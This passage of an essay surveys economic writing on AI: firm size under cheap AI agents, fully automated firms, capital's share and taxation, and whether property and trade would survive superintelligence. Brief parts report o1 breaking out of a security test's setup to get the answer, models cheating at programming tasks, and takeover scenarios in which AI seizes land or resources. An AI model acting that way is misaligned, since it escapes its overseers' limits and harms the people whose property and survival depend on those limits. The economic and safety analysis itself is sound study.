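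Davidson built his own best case for gradual disempowerment on a similar idea. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Owners let their AIs spend part of the profits on the AIs' own goals, and adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that they have no right to judge an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The careful investors who disagree use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. But they would still have money to spend on food, houses and schools, and firms would still profit from selling to them.

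## One giant firm, many small ones, or none, 2023 to 2026

Critch and Davidson both imagined economies in which many firms keep competing. AI could change that too. In Coase's theory, a firm shrinks when outside deals get cheaper and grows when management gets cheaper, and AI will probably make both cheaper. If AI agents cut the furniture maker's cost of an outside deal from $10 to $1, even her first inside job, at $2, would cost more than an outside deal, and a set of contracts would replace her firm.

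### Cheaper deals with outsiders

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, argued that AI agents will make markets much cheaper to use. Many transaction costs are the cost of human time, and software could do the same work for very little. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, compare them, book the job and follow up. People often settle because their time is valuable, but an agent could start bargaining over a summer rental 18 months ahead while keeping many other negotiations open.

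Shahidi and colleagues expect these savings to cause large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. Coase argued that firms have employees partly because a buyer cannot yet say what work will be needed. That reason would weaken if an agent could find a contractor and agree terms in seconds, because the buyer could wait until the need arose and then make a new contract.

Agents might also make some markets workable for the first time. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as students and colleges, so that no student and college would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Their method requires everyone to rank the options, and few people would rank a thousand employers. An agent could draw up the ranking from a description of what the person wanted. The method could then match freelancers with projects without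 a manager to assign them.

But markets can work less well when deals become easier to make. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one opening each. If everyone applies for five jobs, each employer receives 50 applications on average. If everyone's agent applies for every job, each employer receives 1,000 and can't tell from an application who particularly wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues mention employers who are already flooded with AI-written applications. An employer can avoid this by giving the work to existing staff, so congestion in markets is a reason to keep firms large.

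Sellers would respond too. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected easier comparison to remove them. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to hide their true prices in more sophisticated ways, and others to look for inputs that trick an agent into a bad decision. Buyers may also use what they call "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. These agents know the platform well but may steer people towards whatever the platform profits from selling. A platform could also shut out agents that customers bring themselves. An economy of tiny firms might therefore depend on a few very large companies that own the platforms and the AI models.

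The paper is about markets in the near future and excludes superintelligence. In slides for a workshop on it, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) listed among their assumptions that people will still have wants after transformative AI and will use markets to satisfy some of them. They therefore assumed that markets would survive, as Hanson did in his model. The paper doesn't compare the savings on outside deals with the savings inside a firm, where the same software could assign tasks and check the work.

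Faster negotiation would not remove every obstacle to dealing with outside firms. Suppose a supplier spends a year learning exactly what one customer needs. The customer can then threaten to leave unless the price falls, because the supplier's knowledge is worth little to anyone else. A supplier who expects this will learn less in the first place. The problem comes from bargaining power, and the usual remedy is to change who owns the assets involved.

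### Who should own the café

Daron Acemoglu asked in the title of a 2023 article whether AI-enabled centralized control would work. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) cite the article as similar in spirit to their own analysis and answer the question with a mathematical model of ownership. They conclude that powerful AI favours larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

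The model uses the property rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so people who work together have to bargain over the proceeds afterwards. An asset's owner can take it elsewhere if bargaining fails, and so gets a larger share and has a stronger reason to work hard beforehand. Everyone still does too little, because the others take part of any gain. The best arrangement is the one that encourages the most useful effort.

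Suppose two managers each run a café and a headquarters deals with both. Headquarters could own the cafés (central ownership), or each manager could own hers (local ownership). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the choice with two numbers:

- The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters can direct both cafés together.
- Local autonomy α is the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could still earn with her own café and no headquarters.

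The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each one the average of what they would add if everyone joined the business in a random order. Three parties can join in six orders. In two of them the manager joins last, and completing the group is worth the same to her under either kind of ownership. In one she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining three she joins before headquarters and adds only what she produces alone, because in the model the managers cannot team up without it.

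Say that an extra day of her effort is worth $60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Under central ownership, headquarters brings both cafés, so the order in which she joins it first is worth 60λ/6, or 10λ dollars. She gets nothing from the three orders in which she starts alone, because she owns no café. Under local ownership she gets 60/6 = $10 from joining headquarters and 60α/2 = 30α dollars from starting alone. Central ownership therefore encourages her more if 10λ > 10 + 30α, which simplifies to

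λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, she would get more under central ownership only if λ exceeds 1.6. Local ownership would give her $16, while central ownership would give her $15 if λ is 1.5 and $18 if λ is 1.8. When a manager can do nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough to make central ownership better for her. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can sometimes be better overall even if λ is below the threshold.

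Now suppose, as Hayek did, that each manager has knowledge of her neighbourhood that she cannot pass on, and that her ovens are useless without it. When she and headquarters work together without the other manager, the other manager's café contributes nothing, even if headquarters owns it, so λ disappears from the comparison. Central ownership would take away the manager's fallback and give headquarters no extra reason to invest, so local ownership is always better.

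AI could make λ matter again by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that sales data and machine learning already let Walmart's headquarters know more than a shopkeeper about surplus stock or a customer's favourite ice cream. AI systems can also learn unwritten skills from records of people at work. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

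Headquarters must also be able to use all this information. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Greater processing capacity therefore helps central ownership even if nothing else changes.

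Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe several forces against centralization. Machines may keep making mistakes in rare situations with little data. Messages take time to travel, so a trading program or a rover on Mars has to make some decisions locally. Governments can block mergers, and people may insist on a human judge or therapist. Local decisions may also work better in times of turbulence and innovation, they say, and a Singularity would be such a time.

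The model is less informative about an economy without human managers. In the model, ownership matters because people work harder when they expect to keep the gains. A copy of an AI that already shares its owner's goals would work just as hard under any ownership arrangement. Ownership would then affect who collected the income and who could overrule whom, but not how much effort went into the cafés. AIs with goals of their own might still need the incentive of keeping the gains.

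### What retailing shows, and Goldfarb's reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence of centralization in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level", said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers now make over 40% of sales, up from less than 15% in the 1970s. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

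This fits the theory, but many other things also helped large retailers, including cheap imports, suburban roads and mergers. The computers of the 1980s were also very different from transformative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that past trends may not predict its effects. The studies they cite also find that firms that spend heavily on information technology grow mainly in sales and much less in staff, so a firm can grow by one measure while shrinking by another.

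The economist Avi Goldfarb, replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, thinks they may be wrong about where the hard-to-transfer knowledge is. In a restaurant franchise, headquarters has the skills in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of what the local manager does. If AI made headquarters' skills transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could move outward like this, but expect the gains from coordination to favour the centre wherever λ is high and α is low.

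Goldfarb's other arguments are about who will have the technology. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. Generative AI has also spread faster than computers or the internet did, and he finds no specific reason in their paper why more powerful AI would be harder to get. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers logistics and data tools that only large firms used to have. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with using a model of one organization to draw conclusions about command economies. That objection is fair, because even if every café chain were fully centralized, there could still be hundreds of chains.

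Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee to illustrate centralization, but Goldfarb thinks it could equally illustrate radical decentralization. The difference depends on how many such companies there are, not on how many people each employs. It would be centralization if a few of them replaced thousands of ordinary companies, and decentralization if millions of people each ran their own.

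### One manager, copied

The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the case for enormous firms most vividly in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He was only 25% confident that it was roughly right. He thought people paid too much attention to how clever a single AI would be and too little to what many AIs could do because they are digital.

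A company today can't hire as many excellent engineers as it wants. Once an AI has the skills of the best engineer, including those no one has written down, the company can run a million copies of it. It can also copy a successful team and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. Training an AI deeply in a narrow subject becomes worthwhile, because the cost is spread over every copy.

Patel expected copying to change management even more. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, relies on filtered reports because he cannot follow the work of 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they had learned. Patel thought it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for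 the mega-Sundar, since a single good decision could be worth billions.

Patel's firm would therefore loosen both of Coase's limits on size: the cost of organising extra work and mistakes by management. It would also have little reason to pay another company's profit margin if it could copy whoever was good at the job. So Patel asked whether the first fully automated firm would become a conglomerate that took over the whole economy.

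Copying helps the largest firm only if its rivals cannot do the same. If everyone can rent an equally good AI manager, a new company could have 30,000 of them on its first day. Patel expected intellectual property, such as a trained model and the data behind it, to become the essence of a firm. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or clone equally skilled people, and still lack the driving records that trained Tesla's software. A firm's size would then depend on how well it kept its secrets. Copies of one manager also share its blind spots, so all 30,000 may miss the same mistake.

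Patel himself doubted that a single firm was inevitable. His reason came from the essayist Gwern Branwen.

### Whether profit and loss need rivals

Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, began with the puzzle that markets consist of firms that plan nearly everything internally. He argued that planners inside a firm use quick measures of success, such as the number of daily users, which give fast and detailed guidance but can be wrong. The market tests their plans through bankruptcy, which is slow and crude but which a firm cannot dispute. This limits how far the planning can go wrong.

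His clearest example is a team of programs that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag. During a match, each program learned from the points it earned for actions such as taking a flag. Points came often, but a program could collect many of them and still lose the match, so training on points alone might have led to the wrong behavior. Training on wins alone would have been far too slow, because each result covers thousands of decisions. The researchers therefore kept a population of 30 programs and replaced weak ones with altered copies of those that won.

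Firms also learn little from a single bankruptcy, because it is one yes-or-no outcome of billions of decisions and doesn't show which of them was the mistake. Bankruptcies are informative only across many firms, when most of those that acted one way survive and most of those that acted another way fail. Even then firms improve slowly, because a successful company can't copy itself. It can set up a subsidiary, but the new staff may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. Patel noted that an automated firm would not have this problem, since it could copy its whole workforce. Selection might therefore be much faster among automated firms than among firms today.

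It is less clear what would happen to this test if only one firm remained. Suppose a bakery makes bread for $2 a loaf, although a better method would cost $1. If a rival sells bread for $1.50, the bakery loses money until it improves or closes. Without a rival, it can charge $3 and report a profit of $1 on every loaf, and its accounts don't show the waste. They still partly reflect demand, because customers can refuse to buy bread or buy the firm's rice instead.

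The firm could look for the better method by letting two of its bakeries compete. Patel mentions a similar arrangement in which headquarters gives more capital and computing power to departments that do well. This would work for bread, but headquarters would design the contest, keep score and decide whether to close the loser, and nobody would test headquarters itself. If all its managers were copies with the same mistaken belief about yeast, neither bakery would try the better method. If the only firm failed completely, no healthier firm could replace it.

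Better planning would reduce the need for such tests. Branwen describes a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts by building a model of the situation and planning with it. Cruder methods can fail to learn this in 10,000 attempts. But the planning took so much computing that the program could not handle problems much harder than the pole. A superintelligent manager could presumably go much further, and might discover the cheaper way to bake bread without anyone going bankrupt. It would still need to check its plans against results that it could not itself declare to be good.

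Other checks are therefore possible, but only rivals also check the people or machines in charge. Those rivals may not have to be in business already, because the threat of losing its market to a newcomer may be enough to keep a firm from overcharging or wasting resources. That threat exists only if somebody outside the firm owns enough chips, machines and knowledge to start a competitor, so a firm that owned all of these would not face it.

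### How well the workers coordinate

Patel assumed that copies of an AI would work together almost perfectly. Two groups of economists have instead asked how the size of firms would change as AI improved, and both found that firms might shrink before they grew.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models workers who handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to a more knowledgeable "solver". If each worker can solve a fraction *z* of problems, and each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, one solver can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers. If *h* is 0.1, one solver can support 20 workers who each solve half of their problems, or 50 who each solve 80%.

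Basic AI, which knows about as much as an ordinary worker, does routine work cheaply. Many of the better human workers then become solvers, and the best solvers switch from supervising people to supervising AI, which needs more help. Firms become smaller and less productive on the whole. Advanced AI, which knows as much as today's solvers, has the opposite effect. A firm with one person supervising AI workers may even produce more than any firm did before. But the model allows only two layers, and a firm never uses AI in both, because an AI solver would know nothing its AI workers did not. The model therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen in a company like Patel's.

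*Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), does include firms made entirely of AIs. It distinguishes two abilities that people often group together as intelligence: competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, and coordination, which is the ability to work well with others, for example by passing on information without losing the important parts.

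Their example economy starts with 14 people. Six of them are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and another six are writers with the opposite scores. A firm's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two tasks, so a low average in either task makes *L* low. A team of coders has an *L* of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its *L* is 5. A mixed team of people can therefore beat an AI that is better than any of them alone.

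For a firm with m workers, output per worker is

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1),

where y* is the workers' average coordination and φ measures the gain from dividing up the work. Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75. The middle factor rises quickly as the first few people specialise and then levels off. If y* is below 1, the last factor falls as the firm grows, because each person has more colleagues to keep up with. The two effects balance at the best size,

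m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1.

Competence does not appear in this formula because workers who are twice as skilled produce twice as much in a firm of any size, which leaves the best size unchanged. Coordination, however, matters a great deal. The last column below gives output per worker at the best size when L is 1.

| Coordination (y*) | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
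| 0.97 | 57 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.71 |
| 1 or more | no limit | rises with every extra worker |

The coders and writers score 0.75 at coordination, so they do best in two mixed firms of six. Together the two firms produce 165 units, compared with 159 for one firm of twelve. The other two people are coordinators, who score only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Adding one to each firm raises its best size to seven and makes the other members more productive. A coordinator earns 2.41 in such a firm and would earn 0.70 alone.

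### The jump to a giant firm

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of copies of an AI at a fixed price. If the AI matches the average person in both abilities, its best firms have about seven copies. All 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. If the AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing while its coordination stays the same, its firms still have about seven copies, so extraordinary skill alone would not produce giant firms.

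If coordination passes 1, by contrast, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues call AI that passes this threshold "supercooperative". Copies of one model might reach it because they can share a goal and hand over their complete working state, which people cannot do. In a market with practically unlimited demand, one AI firm then takes almost all production, even if its AI is not especially good at the tasks themselves. AI teams in 2026 were still far below the threshold.

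The approach to the threshold can also be self-reinforcing. Coordination matters more in a larger firm, so if AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm replaces people with AI. This raises its average coordination and lets it grow further. If people still coordinate better, replacing them with AI lowers the average and slows growth.

The jump is sharpest in an infinitely large market, and the figures in the table suggest it could be much milder elsewhere. Going from 57 workers to 1,749 raises output per worker by only about 15%. If coordination were 1.01, a firm with a million workers would produce about 7% more per worker than a firm with a thousand. At 1.1, it would produce twice as much per worker. In a model with perfect competition, a firm with even a 7% advantage eventually wins the whole market. In real industries, inefficient firms survive for decades beside better ones, and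 a tax or loyal customers could outweigh a 7% advantage. Giant firms would have a large advantage only with an AI well past the threshold.

People could lose their jobs long before any giant firm appeared. In one version of the example, AI's skills stay fixed while its coordination improves from 0.80 to 1.04, and people can earn as much outside these firms as it costs to run an AI. When coordination reaches about 0.85, firms made only of AI become cheaper than firms made only of people, and the number of specialists with jobs drops from twelve to zero. By the formula for m*, the best AI firm at that point has only about 11 copies, so a sudden loss of jobs would not be evidence that one firm was taking over.

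In a market with limited demand, the largest firm would shrink again as coordination rose further. Suppose customers want a million units and L is 1. Just past a coordination of 1, one firm would need about 174,000 AI workers to supply them. At 1.1 it would need 58,000, and at 1.2 only 23,000. Competition still wouldn't return, because splitting the work between two firms would raise the cost of each unit.

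Human firms can survive beside the giant in smaller markets. In the paper's example, they survive even when AI is slightly better than every person at everything, because people accept wages low enough to remain worth hiring. Imas and colleagues say this describes conditions near the threshold of superintelligence, and that they did not study what happens if AI keeps improving.

They also say throughout the paper that their results are scenarios, not forecasts, and call the formula for output per worker a little "ad hoc". They expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limits on capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a "firm singularity". The assumption of a fixed price for AI workers also affects the result, since a firm that tried to run billions of copies would soon bid up the price of chips and electricity. The giant firm in the model never exploits its position because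 outsiders are ready to replace the whole industry with a better one. A real firm that owned most of the world's chips would face a much weaker threat of replacement.

According to the paper, the evidence so far suggests that competence has improved faster than coordination. New companies built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other companies founded at the same time and have fewer layers of management. Software developers who use AI work in smaller groups. The founders who chose AI may have preferred small companies anyway, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It is compatible with the growing concentration that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, because it concerns staff and their figures are mostly about sales.

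### A single firm for the whole economy

Even if a single giant dominated each industry, there would still be many firms. One might make all the steel and another all the medicine, and they would trade with each other. They would merge only if running steel and medicine together were cheaper than writing contracts between the two. But AIs that were very good at coordinating work inside each firm might also be very good at bargaining between firms. If both costs fell almost to zero, one firm and a thousand firms could produce much the same goods from the same resources. Imas and colleagues derive a version of this result, in which the boundaries between firms don't affect efficiency if size brings neither gains nor losses. Ownership would then depend less on costs than on politics, secrecy and who got there first.

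If one firm absorbed all the others, some markets would remain. The firm might still sell bread and holidays to the public, and people might still trade its shares. But nobody would buy or sell a furnace, a railway or a chip factory, because every possible buyer and seller would be part of the same company. Mises's argument against socialism would apply in full, since it doesn't depend on whether the single owner of the furnaces is a state or a group of shareholders. The share price would value the whole company but would not show whether it should build a railway. The firm would have to use shadow prices, as a socialist planner would.

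Profit would also lose most of its meaning. Suppose the firm has 100 customers. One of them owns 90% of the shares and the other 99 split the rest equally. If the firm raises everyone's yearly bill by $100, it collects another $10,000. The main owner pays $100 and gets $9,000 back, while each of the others pays $100 and gets back about $10. Reported profit rises even though nobody has produced anything more. If all 100 people held equal shares, each would get the $100 back.

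A single economy-wide firm would therefore be central planning under private ownership. Scarcity, shop prices and enormous private fortunes could survive in it, but it would not be capitalism in the usual sense, because firms would no longer invest for profit in markets. It would differ from state socialism mainly because votes would be allotted by shareholding rather than equally among citizens. If everyone held equal shares that nobody could sell, this difference would almost disappear.

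Patel worried that AI executives would know everything about their firm while shareholders knew "roughly nothing". Today, shareholders' simplest protection against managers they distrust is to sell their shares and buy a competitor's. If there were only one company, they could still sell, but they would have no other company to invest in or buy from.

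## Whether ownership and trade would hold against superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

Shareholders in a fully automated company get their dividends only if whoever runs it honours their shares. Courts and police enforce such claims today, but a superintelligence might be able to ignore both. Forecasts in which people live on their investments therefore depend on ownership surviving a huge shift in power. Some writers assume it would survive and worry about how unequal the result would be. Others expect property law to fail along with much else. One economist has tried to show that even a hostile superintelligence might prefer trading or taxing to taking everything.

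### Fortunes that never change hands

In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (December 2024), the blogger Rudolf Laine argued that money would buy more after AI replaced human labour than it does now. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever work people can.) Today's rich have trouble buying talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Once anyone with enough money could run copies of the best AI engineer, rich people would no longer have to find talented employees, and talented people without money could no longer sell their skills.

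Scott Alexander summarised and answered Laine's argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten, January 2025). If AI does the work of entrepreneurs too, nobody can get rich by founding a company. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so each person's share of total wealth stays fixed. Laine's best case was a richer, more static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live well, but a person's importance would depend mainly on what an ancestor had done before AGI arrived.

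Alexander doubted that the shares would stay fixed. Suppose investments grow 1,000-fold in the first year and the government pays everyone $50,000. Someone who invests half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all has the next $50,000. The largest gap might then be between early savers and people born later. He also thought voters would quite likely tax large fortunes once growth no longer depended on letting people keep them. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026), he described capture by a few oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and unlimited plenty.

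### Why capital's share could approach 100%

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expected inequality to grow instead of staying fixed. They started from Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich pull away from everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40%.

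The production function used earlier for land and machines shows what would change if machines could replace workers. Workers now take the place of land, their number stays fixed, and they start with 60% of income. As before, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

| Machines per worker | Labour's share if σ = 0.5 | Wage if σ = 0.5 | Labour's share if σ = 2 | Wage if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
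| 1 | 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.7 | 13% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 2.8 | 1.5% | 41 |

When σ is 0.5, workers collect nearly all the income, as landowners did in the earlier example. When σ is 2, the machines stay useful as they multiply, so their owners' share of income approaches 100%.

But the workers in the last column earn 41 times as much as before, even though their share has almost vanished. Labour's share can fall to zero without anyone's wage falling. Wages fall only if a machine can do practically all of a worker's tasks for less money, as in Hanson's model. Trammell and Patel later added a note that wages might be very high under "full automation", by which they mean only that every product has an acceptable machine-made alternative.

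In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson predicted that customers would keep paying for art, companionship and podcasts because a human supplied them. If people spent most of their growing incomes on such things, labour would keep a large share of total income however cheap machine-made goods became.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht agreed that capital's share could rise to 60% or 70%, but thought it would take extreme assumptions to reach 100%. Either machines must replace workers perfectly, or owners must keep accumulating machines forever. Endless accumulation requires that an extra machine always earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward people for saving, however many machines already exist.

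Suppose σ is 2 and a machine costs as much as one worker with one machine produces in a year. An extra machine then returns 40% of its cost each year at first, and the return falls towards 16% as machines multiply. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want 3%, the return stays above the required 8%, and labour's share falls towards zero. If fast progress makes machines lose 30% a year, as Albrecht considers plausible for AI hardware, the required return rises to 33%. Investors then stop adding machines at about two per worker, and capital's share levels off at 48%.

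The obstacle is probably smaller than in that example. Most of the 30% is obsolescence, and an investor who replaces an obsolete chip gets a better one for the money. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double every year also implies returns well above 33%. Albrecht's condition is more likely to fail later, when land or energy runs short. Landowners would then collect much of the income, which would not help workers.

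### A global tax on capital

If nearly all income goes to capital, incomes become as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The poorest half of Americans own about 1% of the country's publicly traded shares. Many own a house instead, but the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of that price is for an old building and a location near other people, which would be of little use to a robot factory.

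The gap would then widen, because some people save more than others and large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 50% a year in an economy that grows by 40%. The family's share of the economy would double every ten years. A yearly tax of 10% of the fortune would reduce its growth to 35%, and the family's share would halve about every 19 years.

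Trammell and Patel therefore favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, and want it to be global because investors could easily avoid a national one. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could respond to a higher tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. With returns of 5%, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take at most a year, and robot factories could move to countries without skilled workers. Taxes on land and minerals would avoid this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, so taxing them would not be enough to limit inequality.

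Albrecht objects that even a global tax would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If governments take half of all capital income, firms must earn 10% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn 6% or 8%. Workers have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. Coordination between countries doesn't prevent this, because people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

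This is a good argument against relying on a capital tax during a long transition in which most people still live on wages. It weakens as wages become a smaller share of income. If wages are 1% of income, a tax that halves them costs workers very little compared with what it could pay them. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth. In a note added in January 2026, they say that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving but would let ownership, and with it political power, become ever more concentrated.

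### Whether property law would still apply

Stratechery found it odd to suppose that an AI with such abilities would remain under human control and obey the property law of 2025. In *Dos Capital* (January 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that extreme inequality follows from the premises of *Capital in the 22nd Century*, but listed several premises that he thought the paper left unstated. These were that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions while dealing with far cleverer machines, and that everyone respects property rights at any scale, up to whole galaxies. He quoted Yudkowsky, who compared claiming to own things in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea.

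Trammell and Patel wrote that they wanted only to explore what follows if Piketty's model applies to a world of growth driven by capital. They did not try to prove these premises, so their conclusion is conditional. Objections to the premises do not refute it, but they do make it a poor guide to what someone should expect or invest in.

*on owning galaxies*, an essay posted on an online forum, uses history to argue against the premises. The Aztecs had great wealth, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it from them. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last as long as someone with enough power enforces them. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but people would not be part of that agreement.

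In the discussion below the essay, Alexander described how property could survive even if no AI valued it for its own sake. AI companies already train their models to follow written specifications that tell them to serve users and obey the law. If that training still worked on a superintelligence, the AI would uphold the existing legal order. A company head who wanted the AI to obey him alone would have to change the specification without his staff, shareholders or government stopping him. Other commenters replied that current models still cheat at programming tasks, and that a whole company might agree to betray everyone else. On this account, the survival of ownership depends on whether developers can make an AI reliably follow its instructions.

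Legal ownership might also survive but matter less and less. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled politics, and could have paid for the factories and railways. Yet in many countries they lost their dominance peacefully within 200 years. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, but landowners no longer run the British economy.

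Beren Millidge's explanation is that most growth came from new firms in new industries, which outsiders understood better than landlords did. An investor today can buy shares in every large listed company and still miss the start-ups that will overtake them. Managers also know more about their companies than shareholders do, and Millidge, like Patel, expected AI to widen that gap. If AIs could own property, some of the new wealth would go to them.

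How quickly human owners lose their share of the economy depends on how much of the growth on their capital they keep. If the economy doubles each round and they keep 99% of that growth, their share takes about 138 doublings to fall by half. If they keep only 50%, their share falls to about 6% of its original size after ten doublings, although they are 58 times richer than at the start. Millidge thought incumbents have usually kept less than half. He expected people to live better than ever but lose control unless they prevented AIs from becoming independent economic agents.

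### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might keep their place in the economy if AIs gained from trading with them. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrated it with two countries:

| Country | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
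| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both countries get what they want, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Trade helps because the two countries give up different amounts of one good to make the other. In the time it takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both benefit if they trade a hot dog for anything between 1.5 and 2.25 buns. These ratios would stay the same if Freedonia became a million times faster at both jobs, so it would still gain a little by trading. But a Sylvanian, who makes one hot dog an hour, could never earn more than 2.25 buns an hour.

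The arithmetic also depends on Sylvanians surviving and having somewhere to work. Suppose a family can grow $20,000 worth of food a year on a field, while a superintelligence could earn $1 million a year by covering it with solar panels. A family that owns the field can lease it to the superintelligence and live very well, but a family that rents the field will lose it to the higher bidder, and the theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that its wages will pay for food grown elsewhere. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because, for most jobs, a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

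A family that owns the field could still lose it, because the superintelligence might gain $1,000 a year by hiring the family and $1 million by having the field. It will pay rent only if taking the field by force would cost more. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America. Europeans could gain from trade with Native Americans, but the land was worth more to them.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answers people who think that AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. It argues that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than half a billionth of the light, but that the small size of the loss wouldn't by itself give it a reason to do so. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77,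 and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. People could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

The argument is sound as a reply to people who rely only on the size of the solar system. It also shows that AIs would need very little concern for people to spare the sunlight they need. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a minute fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He doesn't expect AIs to have even that much concern by default, and he thinks competition will keep producing AIs that pursue their goals relentlessly, because an easygoing one earns its developer less. His evidence includes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start and gained access to the system running the test to get the answer. The test shows that o1 persisted at an assigned task,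 but not that an AI would try to take all the Sun's light.

### An AI that can trade or steal

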